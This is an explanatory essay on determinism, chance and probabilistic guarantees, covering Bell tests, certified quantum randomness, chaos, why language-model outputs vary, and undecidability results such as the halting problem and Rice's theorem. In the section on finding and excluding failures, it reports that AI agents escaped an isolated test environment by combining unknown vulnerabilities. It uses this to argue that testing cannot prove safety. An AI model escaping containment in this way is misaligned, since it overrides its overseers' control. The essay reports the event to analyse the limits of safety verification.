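# Non-deterministic processes and probabilistic guarantees where exact proof is impossible

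## Chance, ignorance and proof

A probabilistic guarantee is a proved statement that, under stated assumptions, the probability of a failure or error is at most a given value. Engineers, statisticians and computer scientists rely on such guarantees when they cannot prove that nothing will go wrong. Sometimes they cannot prove it because the outcome is not yet determined. In other cases a definite answer exists, but nobody has a method, or enough computing time, to find it. Probabilities are used in both cases but mean different things in each, and judgements about the safety of aircraft, ciphers or AI systems often mix the two.

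On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing in the present state of an atom of tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, determines when it will decay. The quadrillionth decimal digit of pi, however, has only one possible value, and finding it only takes enough work. The trillionth digit was once unknown too, but Guinness World Records' *Pi-high computing achievement* (2026) describes a record calculation that reached 314 trillion digits, still well short of a quadrillion. Now suppose a computer program goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards, looks for two primes that add up to each, and crashes at the first number for which it finds none. Its code determines every step it will take, but watching it run for a year without a crash does not show whether it will crash later.

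### Determinism, chance and credence

A system is deterministic if its complete state at one time, together with the laws that govern it, fixes every later state. The program is deterministic, assuming unlimited memory and hardware that never faults. Tritium atoms apparently are not, since two atoms in the same state can decay years apart.

Chance is a probability that belongs to a process, whatever anyone believes about it. Tritium has a half-life of about 12.3 years, so each atom has a chance of roughly 5.5% of decaying within the next year, as it did before anyone knew tritium existed. Credence is a person's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Someone who has no idea what the quadrillionth digit of pi is may reasonably give each of the ten candidates a credence of 1/10, even though no random process produces the digit. Engineers make much the same distinction between aleatory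 and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatory uncertainty (from *alea*, Latin for a die) comes from the process itself and remains however much the observer knows about the present, while epistemic uncertainty comes from the observer's ignorance and shrinks with information or calculation.

Uncertainty that comes from chance can turn into uncertainty that comes from ignorance. In *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis describes a walker who enters a labyrinth at 11:00 and tosses a coin at every fork. The chance of reaching the centre by noon might be 42% at the start, 26% at 11:30 after some bad turns, 78% at 11:45, and 100% once the walker arrives at 11:49. A friend outside who hears nothing has no reason to change an initial estimate of 42%. By 11:49 the outcome is settled, and the friend is uncertain only because they don't know it.

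Predictability depends on the forecaster's data and computing power, whereas the definition of determinism above mentions no observer. Pierre-Simon Laplace described determinism through a vast intelligence that could see the whole future, and writers have confused the two ideas ever since. A deterministic system can be impossible to predict far ahead from measurements of finite precision, as chaotic systems are. Antony Eagle, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chance versus Randomness*, cites a theorem Paul Humphreys published in 1978 showing that some deterministic theories have systems whose successive states no algorithm can compute. Whether any physical system behaves that way is unclear.

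Philosophers disagree about whether a deterministic world could contain chances other than 0 and 1. Most have assumed that it could not, because anyone who knew the full present state and the laws could work out the future, so probability could only measure ignorance. Barry Loewer and others reply that the best overall description of a deterministic world might still include probabilities, and that these would count as chances. Lewis avoided the problem for coin tosses, which he counted as genuine chance processes because air resistance depends partly on chemical bonds forming and breaking by chance.

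### Chance processes and random sequences

In everyday speech, "random" and "by chance" are interchangeable, but Eagle distinguishes them in his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He uses "chance" to describe the process that produces an outcome. A tossed coin and a coin laid down by hand may both show heads, but only the tossed coin does so by chance. He uses "random" to describe a sequence of outcomes with no pattern that would allow a description shorter than the sequence itself. Mathematicians make this exact with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs the sequence. A string of *n* binary digits counts as random if that length is about *n*. Most strings are random in this sense because there are too few short programs to produce them all. Any one method of compression can shorten fewer than one string in 500 by ten or more digits.

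Either property can occur without the other. A thousand tosses of a fair coin may give more than 700 heads, though the probability is below one in 10^35. Every one of those heads would have come about by chance, but the sequence would fail the test of randomness, because a code that exploits the surplus of heads can store it in about 880 binary digits plus a short decoding program. The ordinary output of a biased coin is compressible in the same way. A pseudorandom generator is an algorithm that stretches a short starting number, the seed, into a long stream of digits that passes many statistical tests for randomness. If chance picks the seed, the whole stream came about by chance, yet the seed and the algorithm together describe it briefly.

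Eagle's example of randomness without chance is the baker's transformation, a rule for moving the points of a square. The rule stretches the square to twice its width and half its height, cuts it down the middle, and stacks the right half on top of the left. If a point's horizontal position is written as a binary fraction, the first digit shows which half of the square the point is in, and each application of the rule deletes that digit and moves the next one up. A record of whether the point is in the left or right half at each step therefore reproduces the digits of its starting position. For almost every starting position, those digits form a random sequence with the statistics of fair coin tosses, even though the rule is deterministic.

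Eagle's argument depends on treating randomness as a property of sequences. In the earlier *Randomness is Unpredictability*, Eagle (2005) preferred instead to tie randomness to what an observer can predict, partly because biologists and chaos researchers call processes random without supposing that they violate determinism. On both accounts, a sequence can be disorderly without coming from a chance process. For example, digits that pass every test in a statistical battery may come from a generator whose seed somebody else knows, and that person can predict every digit.

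### The Principal Principle

Chance and credence are distinct, but a person who knows a chance ought to take notice of it. Lewis called the rule the Principal Principle. In words: if you know the chance of an outcome, and know nothing else that bears on the outcome except by way of its chance, your credence in the outcome should equal the chance. In symbols:

C(A | X & E) = x

Here C is any reasonable initial credence function, A is the outcome, X is the proposition that the chance of A at a given time equals x, and E is the rest of the evidence, which must be admissible. Lewis calls evidence admissible if it bears on the outcome only through what it shows about the chance. In his example, a coin landed heads in 86 of its last 100 tosses, but you remain sure that its chance of heads is 50%. Your credence in heads on the next toss should still be 50%, because the past tosses are admissible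 evidence. A reliable witness's report of how the coin landed is inadmissible, and anyone who hears it should abandon the 50%.

Usually the chance itself is uncertain. Lewis supposes a credence of 27% that the chance of heads is 50%, 22% that it is 35%, and 51% that it is 80%. The credence in heads should then be the weighted average, 0.27 × 0.50 + 0.22 × 0.35 + 0.51 × 0.80 = 0.62. By the same rule, a calculated failure rate for a type of machine affects how confident an assessor should be about a particular machine of that type. An assessor who thinks the calculation may be wrong has to average over that possibility too.

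The formula has one known flaw, called undermining, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Some Basic Principles About Chance* explains. Some philosophers hold that the whole pattern of actual events, including future ones, fixes the chances. Suppose a coin has been tossed only a few times and its present chance of heads is 1/2. It has a tiny positive chance of landing heads on all of its next million tosses. But that pattern would make its chance of heads close to 1, so on this view the coin cannot both have a chance of 1/2 and land heads on all those tosses. The Principal Principle still requires a positive credence in the million heads, given the chance of 1/2. Lewis and others repaired the rule by making credence follow the chance of the outcome conditional on the evidence. The repaired rule gives the same answer as the original for nearly all particular events, and philosophers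 who deny that events fix the chances can keep the original.

### Choices without probabilities

A process can be non-deterministic without having probabilities for its outcomes. The philosopher John Norton described a ball at rest on top of a dome of a special shape. Newton's equations have a solution in which the ball stays there for ever, and others in which it slides off at any moment in any direction. The equations give no probability for when the ball leaves, and nobody can assign equal probabilities to equal intervals of time, because over an infinite time they cannot add up to 1.

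Computer scientists work with a tamer version of this every day. In their field nondeterminism means several possible next steps with no probabilities attached to them. Suppose that two parts of a program each read a shared counter, add 1 and write the result back. Starting from 0, the counter should end at 2. If both parts read it before either writes, it ends at 1. The order depends on the operating system, and the programmer's model contains no probability for it. The usual standard of correctness is accordingly strict: the program must give the right result in every possible order. (The theory of computational complexity also uses imaginary nondeterministic machines with a far more generous standard, under which one successful run among all the possible runs is enough.)

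In a probabilistic program, the choices have probabilities. If a fair coin decided at each step which part of the program ran next, the counter would be wrong with probability 1/2. No real operating system schedules programs this way. An analyst who assigns probabilities to a nondeterministic choice to get a failure rate is adding an assumption, and the failure rate is only as reliable as that assumption.

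### Truth, proof and computation

A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a fixed rule, so a machine could check it line by line. A mathematical statement is provable from a set of axioms if some proof from those axioms ends with it, but it can be true without being provable from them. The answers to a class of questions are computable if a single procedure gives the right answer to every question in the class after finitely many steps.

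The three go together for the digits of pi. One procedure computes every digit, and a record of its steps can serve as the outline of a proof that a given digit is correct. The three may not go together for the program that searches through the even numbers. If it crashes, the run up to that point proves that it does. If it never crashes, no amount of running will prove that, and only a general argument about even numbers and primes could. The question of whether a program ever crashes is undecidable in general, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program. Some other questions are decidable but intractable, which means that a procedure could answer them, but only with more computation than anyone could supply.

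People still want to attach probabilities to such questions, but the standard axioms give every logical truth a probability of 1, so a perfectly coherent believer would already be certain of every digit of pi. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience. No actual person satisfies it, and even the seemingly sensible credence of 1/10 in each possible value of an uncomputed digit violates it. Mathematicians have proposed weaker rules, under which an algorithm assigns probabilities to unproved statements and revises them as it computes. The rules require that no efficient betting strategy can win unlimited money from the algorithm.

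### The form of a guarantee

Understanding a probabilistic guarantee requires knowing what is random, what is bounded and what is assumed. For example, multiplying out two complicated polynomial formulas in one variable to check whether they are the same might take very long. If both have degree at most 100, an algorithm can instead pick a whole number from 1 to 1,000,000, each with equal probability, and evaluate both formulas there. If the values differ, the formulas are different. If the values agree, the algorithm reports that the formulas are the same, which could be wrong. But two different polynomials of degree at most 100 agree at no more than 100 points, so the probability of a wrong report is at most 100 in 1,000,000, or 1 in 10,000.

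The algorithm's only random step is picking the number, and the bound is on the probability that it wrongly reports two different formulas as the same. The bound is a proven theorem that assumes the number is picked uniformly and independently of the formulas, so the only doubt is whether those assumptions hold. If an opponent knows the seed of the generator that picks the number, they can write two different formulas that agree at that number, and the algorithm will err every time.

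The probability in a guarantee can come from four places.

1. The process itself. A tritium atom survives the coming year with probability of about 94.5%, because of how tritium behaves.
2. The algorithm's own random choices. The comparison of polynomials is an example. The formulas are as definite as any digit of pi, and the bound holds for the worst possible pair of them.
3. The choice of test cases. Eagle recounts Ronald Fisher's thought experiment about a woman who claims to taste whether the milk or the tea went into the cup first. She receives eight cups, four of each kind, in an order that the experimenter knows and she does not. There are 70 ways to pick four cups out of eight, so if the experimenter drew the order at random, someone with no such ability would sort them all correctly with probability 1/70. That figure rests on the draw and requires no theory of how she guesses.
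4. The assessor's belief. Somebody who says that the quadrillionth digit of pi is not a 7, with probability 9/10, is reporting a credence. Another assessor with more information could properly give another number.

Calculations about repeated trials or test cases usually assume that the cases are i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed), meaning that each is drawn from the same distribution and is unaffected by the others. Either condition can fail without the other. If balls are drawn without replacement from an urn with five black and five white, the first and second balls each have a probability of 1/2 of being black before the drawing starts. Once the first turns out black, the probability for the second falls to 4/9, so the draws are identically distributed but not independent. A part that wears out may produce failures that are independent but not identically distributed, because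 the probability of failure rises with wear.

Statisticians usually attach a confidence level to what they infer from tests, and readers very often mistake its meaning. A confidence level is how often a statistical procedure gives a correct bound over repeated use. If a tester runs a machine on 299 i.i.d. cases and sees no failures, a standard procedure reports, at 95% confidence, that the failure rate is at most 1%. This is because a machine with a failure rate of 1% would pass all 299 cases with probability 0.99^299, just under 5%, and a worse machine would be even less likely to pass them all. It does not follow that there is a 95% probability that this machine's failure rate is 1% or less. In a factory whose machines all fail in 2% of cases, nearly all of them will fail often enough in testing to receive a higher, true bound, so the procedure is right at least 95% of the time. But about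 one machine in 420 will pass all 299 tests by luck, and for every such machine the procedure will falsely report a failure rate of at most 1%.

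## Processes whose outcome is not fixed or cannot be forecast

Two tritium atoms that decay years apart may have differed all along in some property that physicists have yet to discover. Albert Einstein and others thought quantum mechanics was incomplete. They suspected that it yields only probabilities because it leaves out hidden variables, properties that would determine every result. Observing single atoms could never show whether such variables exist, because a suitable hidden variable can account for any decay time. In 1964 the physicist John Bell showed that measurements on pairs of particles could test a large class of hidden-variable theories.

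### Bell's theorem

In a Bell test, two distant stations, A and B, each hold one particle of a pair. In every trial a random bit at each station selects one of two measurements, and the measurement gives either +1 or −1. Write *a* and *b* for the two bits, *x* and *y* for the two results, and E(*a*,*b*) for the average of the product *xy* over all trials with those bits. The CHSH quantity, named after the physicists Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt, combines the four averages:

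S = E(0,0) + E(0,1) + E(1,0) − E(1,1)

Suppose that each particle carries hidden variables that fix its result for either measurement, and that nothing done at one station can affect the other during a trial. Each trial then has four definite values: *x*₀ and *x*₁ for the two possible measurements at A, and *y*₀ and *y*₁ for those at B. By simple algebra,

*x*₀*y*₀ + *x*₀*y*₁ + *x*₁*y*₀ − *x*₁*y*₁ = *x*₀(*y*₀ + *y*₁) + *x*₁(*y*₀ − *y*₁)

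If *y*₀ and *y*₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. If they are opposite, the first is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. The expression is therefore always 2 or −2, so its average cannot exceed 2. An experimenter sees only one of the four products in each trial. But if the random bits have nothing to do with the hidden variables, the trials that reveal a given product are a fair sample of all the trials, so S cannot exceed 2 except by a statistical fluctuation. Particles that behave randomly cannot exceed the limit either, as long as each one's behaviour depends only on conditions at its own station, because their averages are averages over many possible lists of fixed answers.

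Quantum mechanics allows a higher value. Two particles are entangled if their joint state cannot be described as a separate state for each particle. For a suitable entangled pair and suitable measurements, the first three averages are each 1/√2, about 0.71, and the fourth is −1/√2. S is then 2√2, about 2.83, which is the largest value possible in quantum mechanics.

### The tests of 2015

Physicists had measured violations of Bell's limits for decades, but every experiment left a loophole for a local explanation. If a signal has time to pass between the stations, one particle might react to the measurement chosen for the other (the locality loophole). If the detectors miss many particles, the ones they register may be unrepresentative (the detection loophole). In 2015 three groups each closed both loopholes in a single experiment.

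*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins* (Hensen, Bernien and colleagues, 2015) describes an experiment at Delft in the Netherlands that used single electrons in two diamonds 1,280 metres apart. Each station chose and completed its measurement within the 4.27 microseconds that light needs to cover that distance. A third station between them signalled whenever the two electrons had become entangled, so the team could count every trial that followed a signal. Signals came only a few times an hour, and after 220 hours the team had 245 trials and a value for S of 2.42 ± 0.20.

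They also calculated a p-value of 0.039, meaning that if a local hidden-variable theory were true, the probability of a violation at least this large would be at most 3.9%. The calculation treats the experiment as a game in which a trial is a win if *xy* is +1, except when both bits are 1, where *xy* must be −1. Any list of four fixed answers wins for at most three of the four pairs of bits, so with random bits its probability of winning each trial is at most 3/4, even if the equipment stores information from earlier trials. There were 196 wins in 245 trials, or 80%. As with the eight cups of tea, the probability comes from the experimenters' random choices and requires no theory of how the particles work.

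The first run's p-value of 0.039 is modest evidence. *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond* (Hensen, Kalb and colleagues, 2016) reports a second run of 300 trials, with S at 2.35 ± 0.18 and a p-value of 0.061. Treating both runs as a single test gives a p-value of 0.008, and combining them as two independent tests gives 0.017.

The other two groups used photons, which are much quicker to produce but easily lost. They therefore tested a related inequality that allows for missed particles, provided that the detectors catch more than two thirds of them. Shalm, Meyer-Scott and colleagues ran their test at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (*A strong loophole-free test of local realism*, 2015). Stray background light raised the efficiency they needed to 72.5%, and their two stations achieved about 75%. Their smallest p-value was 5.9 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.3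 × 10⁻⁷ after they allowed for the possibility that a local system could partly predict the random bits. Giustina, Versteegh and colleagues ran theirs in the basement of the Hofburg castle in Vienna (*Significant-loophole-free test of Bell's theorem with entangled photons*, 2015) and obtained a p-value of at most 3.74 × 10⁻³¹ from about an hour of data. They remarked that a p-value this small no longer measures how much confidence the experiment deserves, because a human or systematic error is far more likely than a fluke of that size.

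### What the tests leave open

Bell's argument assumes that the random bits are independent of the hidden variables. Shalm and colleagues point out that no experiment can fully establish this, since any two random number generators share part of their past, and some event in that shared past could have determined both the bits and the hidden variables. Theories that explain the results this way are called superdeterministic. In the second Delft run, the team made such theories less attractive by mixing their random bits with bits derived from the tweets of Justin Bieber and One Direction fans, which the shared past would also have had to determine.

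A deterministic theory can also be consistent with the results if it is nonlocal. In the theory that David Bohm published in 1952, every particle always has a definite position, and the quantum state of the whole system determines how it moves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, Bohm's theory makes the same predictions as standard quantum mechanics if the particles' starting positions have the right statistical distribution. S can exceed 2 in this theory because an event in one place can instantly change the motion of a distant particle. The theory's main weakness is in particle physics, where David Wallace has argued that it does not yet offer an alternative to the field theories physicists use. Bell extended it to such theories, but his version is not deterministic.

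The many-worlds interpretation keeps determinism in another way. It holds that the basic equation of quantum mechanics, which is deterministic, always applies, so every possible result of a measurement occurs, each in its own branch of the world. Bell's derivation assumed that each measurement has a single result, so it does not rule this interpretation out. Chance enters only in interpretations where something interrupts the equation and the quantum state collapses to one result, with a probability given by the theory. Collapse is the traditional textbook account, but critics object that it gives measurement a special role without defining what a measurement is.

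All three approaches yield the same values of S, so a Bell test cannot decide between them. The experiments rule out, at the stated p-values, theories in which local hidden variables independent of the experimenters' choices produce the results. If tritium decay is deterministic, the mechanism must therefore be stranger than an undiscovered property inside each atom. The experiments do not support the broader claim, made in a NIST announcement about random numbers, that scientists had proved Einstein wrong in thinking that nature is not random.

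### Certified randomness

A lottery operator can ignore most of this dispute, because a lottery needs only numbers that nobody could have known in advance. A Bell test can supply them even if the equipment comes from an untrustworthy manufacturer. Suppose an eavesdropper could forecast the result at each station for every pair of random bits. If each forecast depended only on the bit at its own station, S could not exceed 2. If the forecast for A also depended on the bit at B, someone at A who had the forecast could learn B's bit before light could carry it there. So if signals cannot travel faster than light, a value of S above 2 means that no such eavesdropper exists. The argument is about prediction, so it also works in Bohm's deterministic theory, as long as nobody can learn the particles' exact positions.

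Cryptographers measure this unpredictability by min-entropy. A string of digits has *k* bits of min-entropy if the best possible guesser has at most a 2⁻ᵏ chance of guessing the whole string. Raw measurement results are long and very uneven, so a program called an extractor uses a short, independent random seed to turn them into a shorter string that is almost perfectly uniform.

NIST and the University of Colorado run a public service that generates random numbers from quantum measurements. *Traceable random numbers from a nonlocal quantum advantage* (Kavuri, Palfree and colleagues, 2024) describes how it measures entangled photons at stations 110 metres apart, completing 15 million trials in about a minute. If the trials contain at least 820 bits of min-entropy, an extractor turns them into 512 random bits. In the first 40 days, 7,434 of 7,454 attempts succeeded, and software faults in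 the timing equipment caused most of the failures. The protocol guarantees that the output's deviation from perfectly uniform bits, multiplied by the probability that an attempt succeeds, is at most 2⁻⁶⁴, or about 5 in 10²⁰.

The certificate assumes that no signal travels faster than light, that the choice of measurements is independent of the devices, that the team measured times and distances correctly, and that the recording equipment is secure and records results faithfully. The last assumption would ordinarily require trusting the operator. To reduce that trust, NIST, the university and an outside service that supplies the extractor's seed each keep a public log in which every entry contains a digital fingerprint of earlier ones, including entries in the others' logs. Nature Asia (2025) reported Peter Brown's comment that anyone who wanted to alter the output unnoticed would have to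 falsify measurement records and logs at several sites at once.

A customer who rents a quantum computer over the internet cannot check how far apart its parts are, so a Bell test cannot certify that its output is random. Liu, Shaydulin and colleagues (2025), in *Certified randomness using a trapped-ion quantum processor*, relied on speed instead. They sent randomly generated programs to a 56-qubit machine made by Quantinuum (a qubit is the quantum counterpart of a bit). For each program, the machine had to return a string of 56 digits, drawn from the probabilities the program defines, in 2.2 seconds on average. Frontier, then the world's most powerful supercomputer, would have needed about 100 seconds to simulate one program. The team collected 30,010 strings and later checked 1,522 of them on supercomputers, using a score that averages about 1 for a perfect quantum computer and 0 for strings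 unrelated to the programs. The machine scored 0.32, above the threshold of 0.3.

From this they certified 71,313 bits of min-entropy, with an error parameter of one in a million. The certificate holds only against a cheat who runs some programs honestly on a perfect quantum computer and simulates the others on conventional machines with up to four times the power of Frontier. Such a cheat could have passed the test with as few as 1,297 honest answers, and the certified bits come from those. Against a cheat with six times the power of Frontier, the certified rate falls to roughly zero. The certificate also depends on an unproved conjecture that no fast conventional method exists for this kind of simulation. The team said that its many assumptions ruled out immediate commercial use.

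*Certified randomness amplification by dynamically probing remote random quantum states* (Liu, Niroula and colleagues, 2025) reports a later experiment that cut the time available for cheating. The researchers sent programs to Quantinuum's newer Helios machine piece by piece and held back the choice of final measurement until the last moment. An impostor would then have about 30 milliseconds to simulate an answer and would have to be within 4,500 kilometres, since no signal could make the round trip from farther away in that time. The machine scored 0.586 on 64-qubit programs.

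The earlier Quantinuum protocol needed good random numbers to start, but this one can start from a biased and correlated source with less than half a bit of min-entropy per digit. It still needs some randomness to amplify, and there would be none in a superdeterministic world, where the starting digits would be fixed along with everything else.

### Deterministic chaos

A deterministic process can be impossible to forecast. One example starts with a number *x* between 0 and 1 and repeatedly replaces it with 4*x*(1 − *x*). Starting from 0.3, the sequence begins 0.84, 0.5376, 0.9943, 0.0225. The same starting number always gives the same sequence.

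A change of variable shows why forecasts fail. If *x* is written as sin²(πθ), with θ between 0 and 1, the identity sin 2α = 2 sin α cos α makes the new value, 4*x*(1 − *x*), equal to sin²(2πθ). Each step doubles θ and drops the whole-number part. Any error in θ doubles too, and an error in *x* doubles on average. If the starting value is uncertain by 2⁻⁵⁰, less than one part in 10¹⁵, the uncertainty grows to fill the whole interval after about 50 steps. Forecasting ten steps further requires a starting value about a thousand times more precise.

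The same change of variable gives an exact long-run proportion. For almost every starting point, θ spends equal shares of its time in intervals of equal length. *x* is below 0.25 exactly when sin(πθ) is below 1/2, which happens when θ is below 1/6 or above 5/6. These two intervals have a total length of 1/3, so a typical sequence spends exactly one third of its time below 0.25. The general formula is the map's invariant density, 1/(π√(*x*(1 − *x*))), so called because a large collection of starting points with this distribution keeps it at every step. Some starting points are exceptions, such as 0.75, which maps to itself, but a starting point chosen uniformly at random from the interval has probability zero of being one.

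### Telling chaos from chance

If a deterministic rule can produce such disorder, even a long record of observations might seem to fit either chaos or chance. The philosopher Patrick Suppes used theorems by the mathematician Donald Ornstein to argue that, for some processes, a deterministic and a probabilistic description fit any number of observations equally well, so observation could never settle which is right. John Winnie disputed this conclusion.

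The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ball on a frictionless billiard table with a round obstacle in the middle. Each bounce off the obstacle magnifies small differences in direction. An observer who notes every 30 seconds which quarter of the table the ball is in will get a highly random-looking list, but one who divides the table into two-centimetre squares and looks ten times a second will see the ball travel in straight lines.

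As with the baker's transformation, a record of whether the map's *x* is above or below 1/2 looks like fair coin tosses. With *x* measured to three decimal places, a graph of each value against the next traces a parabola, and the rule is obvious. Suppes still has a point about any fixed level of precision, because a version of the map that adds a random nudge at each step, too small for the instrument to register, would fit the same measurements. But a better instrument might reveal the nudges or show that they must be smaller still. How much this matters depends on whether there is a limit to the precision of measurements.

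Bell tests can rule out one kind of chaos without any such improvement. A chaotic mechanism inside each particle could make each particle's results look random on their own, but it would be a local hidden variable, so S for the pair could not exceed 2.

### Exact mathematics without determinism

A random process can have a predictable total even when its individual events cannot be forecast. Suppose a sample contains a million radioactive atoms, each with a 1/2 chance of decaying within one half-life, independently of the others. The expected number of decays is 500,000, and the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is √(1,000,000 × 1/2 × 1/2) = 500. In about 95% of such samples, the count will be within 1,000 (0.2%) of the expected number, although nobody can say which atoms will decay. With only 100 atoms, the expected count is 50 and the standard deviation is 5, so the spread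 relative to the expected count is a hundred times larger.

After 50 steps, the forecaster of the chaotic map similarly cannot give the next value but can give the proportion of values below 0.25. The calculation for the atoms assumes that each atom has a chance of 1/2 and that the atoms are independent, while the calculation for the map assumes that the starting point is not one of the exceptions.

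Nobody can calculate an expected departure time for the ball on Norton's dome, because Newton's equations give no probabilities for when it leaves. In suitable units, a ball that leaves the top at time T has slid a distance of (*t* − T)⁴/144 by time *t*, and this satisfies Newton's equations for every choice of T. David Malament and other philosophers question whether the dome is a proper Newtonian system. Its surface has infinite curvature at the top, which no dome made of atoms could have. The force also changes too abruptly there for the usual theorem that a force and a starting state determine a unique motion to apply.

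### Why language models vary

A language model will often give different answers when asked the same question twice, even though its core calculation involves no chance. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A sampling routine picks a token according to those probabilities and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The routine normally uses a pseudorandom generator, so the same seed and the same probabilities give the same answer, and chance is involved only if the seed was chosen at random. An operator can remove this variation by fixing the seed or by having the routine always pick the most probable token.

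Answers can still differ after that, because computers round their results, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. On a machine that keeps three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 leaves it at 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem, and a language model adds a great many numbers.

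Servers that run language models process requests from many users together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which numbers are added. A different order can change the rounding slightly. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks. Every later token depends on that pick, so the rest of the answer may diverge. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab drew attention to this source of varying output in September 2025.

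A user cannot see the other requests in the batch and has no probabilities for them, so the variation is nondeterministic in the computer scientist's sense. The same additions in the same order always give the same digits, so the arithmetic itself is not random. Engineers can remove the variation by writing routines that add in the same order regardless of batch size, though these usually run more slowly.

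The environment is harder to control. A model that searches the web or operates other software receives different input when a page changes or a service fails, so its answer may change even if its operators have fixed the random seed and the order of additions. Some of these events may be random, and many result from other people's decisions. Testers can record and replay responses from websites and programs to make a test repeatable, but this doesn't reduce variation in real use, where a model that books flights, for example, receives whatever fares the airline shows that day.

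## Definite questions that no general method can settle

If an operator fixed a language model's random seed, the order of its additions and every web page it reads, the model's behaviour would be fully determined, but people might still be unable to find out in advance what it would do. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that some questions about deterministic programs have a definite answer for each program, even though no single procedure can find that answer for every program.

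### The halting problem

The halting problem is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program ever halts on that input. Suppose a program D always gave the right answer. Someone could then write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program halts when given its own code. G runs forever if D answers yes and halts if D answers no. When G is given its own code, it therefore halts exactly when D answers that it does not. D is wrong about G, so no program can solve the halting problem.

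Each candidate for D fails on a different G, and the proof does not identify any program whose behaviour nobody could ever settle. One of two trivial procedures, printing "yes" or printing "no", correctly answers any single yes-or-no question, even if nobody knows which one. Only a class of questions can be undecidable. The program that looks for an even number that is not the sum of two primes is a single case. No such number exists below 4 × 10¹⁸ (Pérez-Acle, 2026, *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*), and a mathematician may yet prove that none exists.

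### Rice's theorem and Gödel's theorem

In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended Turing's result to almost every question about a program's output. His theorem, now called Rice's theorem, covers properties of the function a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

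The proof turns halting questions into questions about the property. Suppose that a program which never outputs anything lacks the property (otherwise, the same argument works with the opposite property), and let Q be a program that has it. For any program M, we can construct a new program that runs M, discards the result, and then runs Q. If M halts, the new program computes the same function as Q and so has the property. If M does not halt, the new program never outputs anything and so lacks it. A procedure that could always tell whether a program has the property would therefore solve the halting problem.

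Rice's theorem covers only properties of the function a program computes. It does not cover whether the code is longer than 100 lines, or whether the program halts within 1,000 steps on a given input, both of which are easy to decide by reading the code or running it. The theorem also applies only to languages that can express every computation, and to procedures that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A procedure that may answer "don't know" can be correct whenever it answers yes or no.

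Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. In its modern form, it applies to any consistent formal system that contains a modest amount of whole-number arithmetic and whose axioms an algorithm can list. For every such system, there is a statement about whole numbers that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

A slightly weaker result follows from the halting problem. Suppose a system proved only true statements and could prove, for every program that never halts, that it never halts. We could then decide whether any program halts by running it while checking the system's proofs one by one. Eventually, either the program would halt or we would find a proof that it never does. But no procedure can solve the halting problem, so for any system that proves only true statements, there is a program that never halts but that the system cannot prove never halts.

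A statement that Gödel's theorem shows to be unprovable in one system can be proved in another. Mathematicians can add the statement as an axiom, though there will be other statements that the enlarged system can neither prove nor disprove. Some useful theories contain too little arithmetic for the theorem to apply. For example, Alfred Tarski found a procedure that decides every statement in the elementary algebra of real numbers.

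### Finding a failure and excluding one

As with the search through the even numbers, running a program can prove that it halts but not that it never will. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, apply this asymmetry to safety. A program is unsafe if there is some input *x* and some number of steps *s* for which running it breaks a stated rule. Logicians call this kind of "there is" statement Σ₁, and one example proves it. A program is safe if it does not break the rule for any *x* or any *s*. This is a "for all" statement, called Π₁, and passing a million tests checks only a million of its infinitely many cases. The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in 1970 that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

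Kang and Kim prove that, in general, failing to find an attack does not show that a program is safe, even if the search uses an AI model trained on every known attack. Consider any search procedure that proposes attacks, checks each one, and stops after a number of attempts that it calculates beforehand. Any attack it reports is real, because it has checked it. Suppose it missed only finitely many unsafe programs. Adding a table of those exceptions would then give a procedure that decides safety for every program, which is impossible if safety is undecidable. The search must therefore miss infinitely many unsafe programs. A better model finds more attacks in the same number of attempts, but it is subject to the same limit.

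They use two events of 2026 to illustrate this. In July, agents built on an unreleased OpenAI model combined previously unknown vulnerabilities to escape from an isolated environment that the company had tested and validated. The company needed to rule out every way out, because the agents needed only one. In October, OpenAI published more than 700 mathematical manuscripts written by another unreleased model. A mathematician needs only one correct proof of each theorem, so failed attempts waste only computing time.

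A proof can cover infinitely many cases without checking each one. Suppose a counter starts at 0 and a program adds 2 to it at every step. The counter will never show 7, because it starts even, adding 2 keeps it even, and 7 is odd. Programmers call a property that every step preserves, such as being even, an invariant, and most safety proofs for software use one. Such a proof needs only one suitable invariant, but the search for it may fail even if the program is safe.

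Some requirements don't have this one-sided pattern. Pérez-Acle considers the rule that a program must eventually answer every request. A request that has waited for a thousand steps may get its answer at the next one, so an observer cannot confirm a violation by watching the program. Nor can the observer confirm compliance, since the next request may never get an answer. He proves that no procedure can confirm all the violations, or all the cases of compliance, without making mistakes. But if the rule sets a deadline for each answer, one late answer proves a violation.

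### A number with unprovable digits

Gregory Chaitin combined the answers to all halting questions into a single number, Omega. Choose a programming language in which every program is a string of 0s and 1s and no program is the beginning of another. Then toss a fair coin for each digit in turn. Omega is the probability that the tosses produce a program that halts:

Ω = Σ 2^(−|*p*|)

The sum is over all programs *p* that halt, and |*p*| is the number of digits in *p*. If 0 and 110 were the only programs that halted, Omega would be 1/2 + 1/8 = 0.625. The value of Omega depends on the language, but once the language is chosen, the value is as definite as that of pi.

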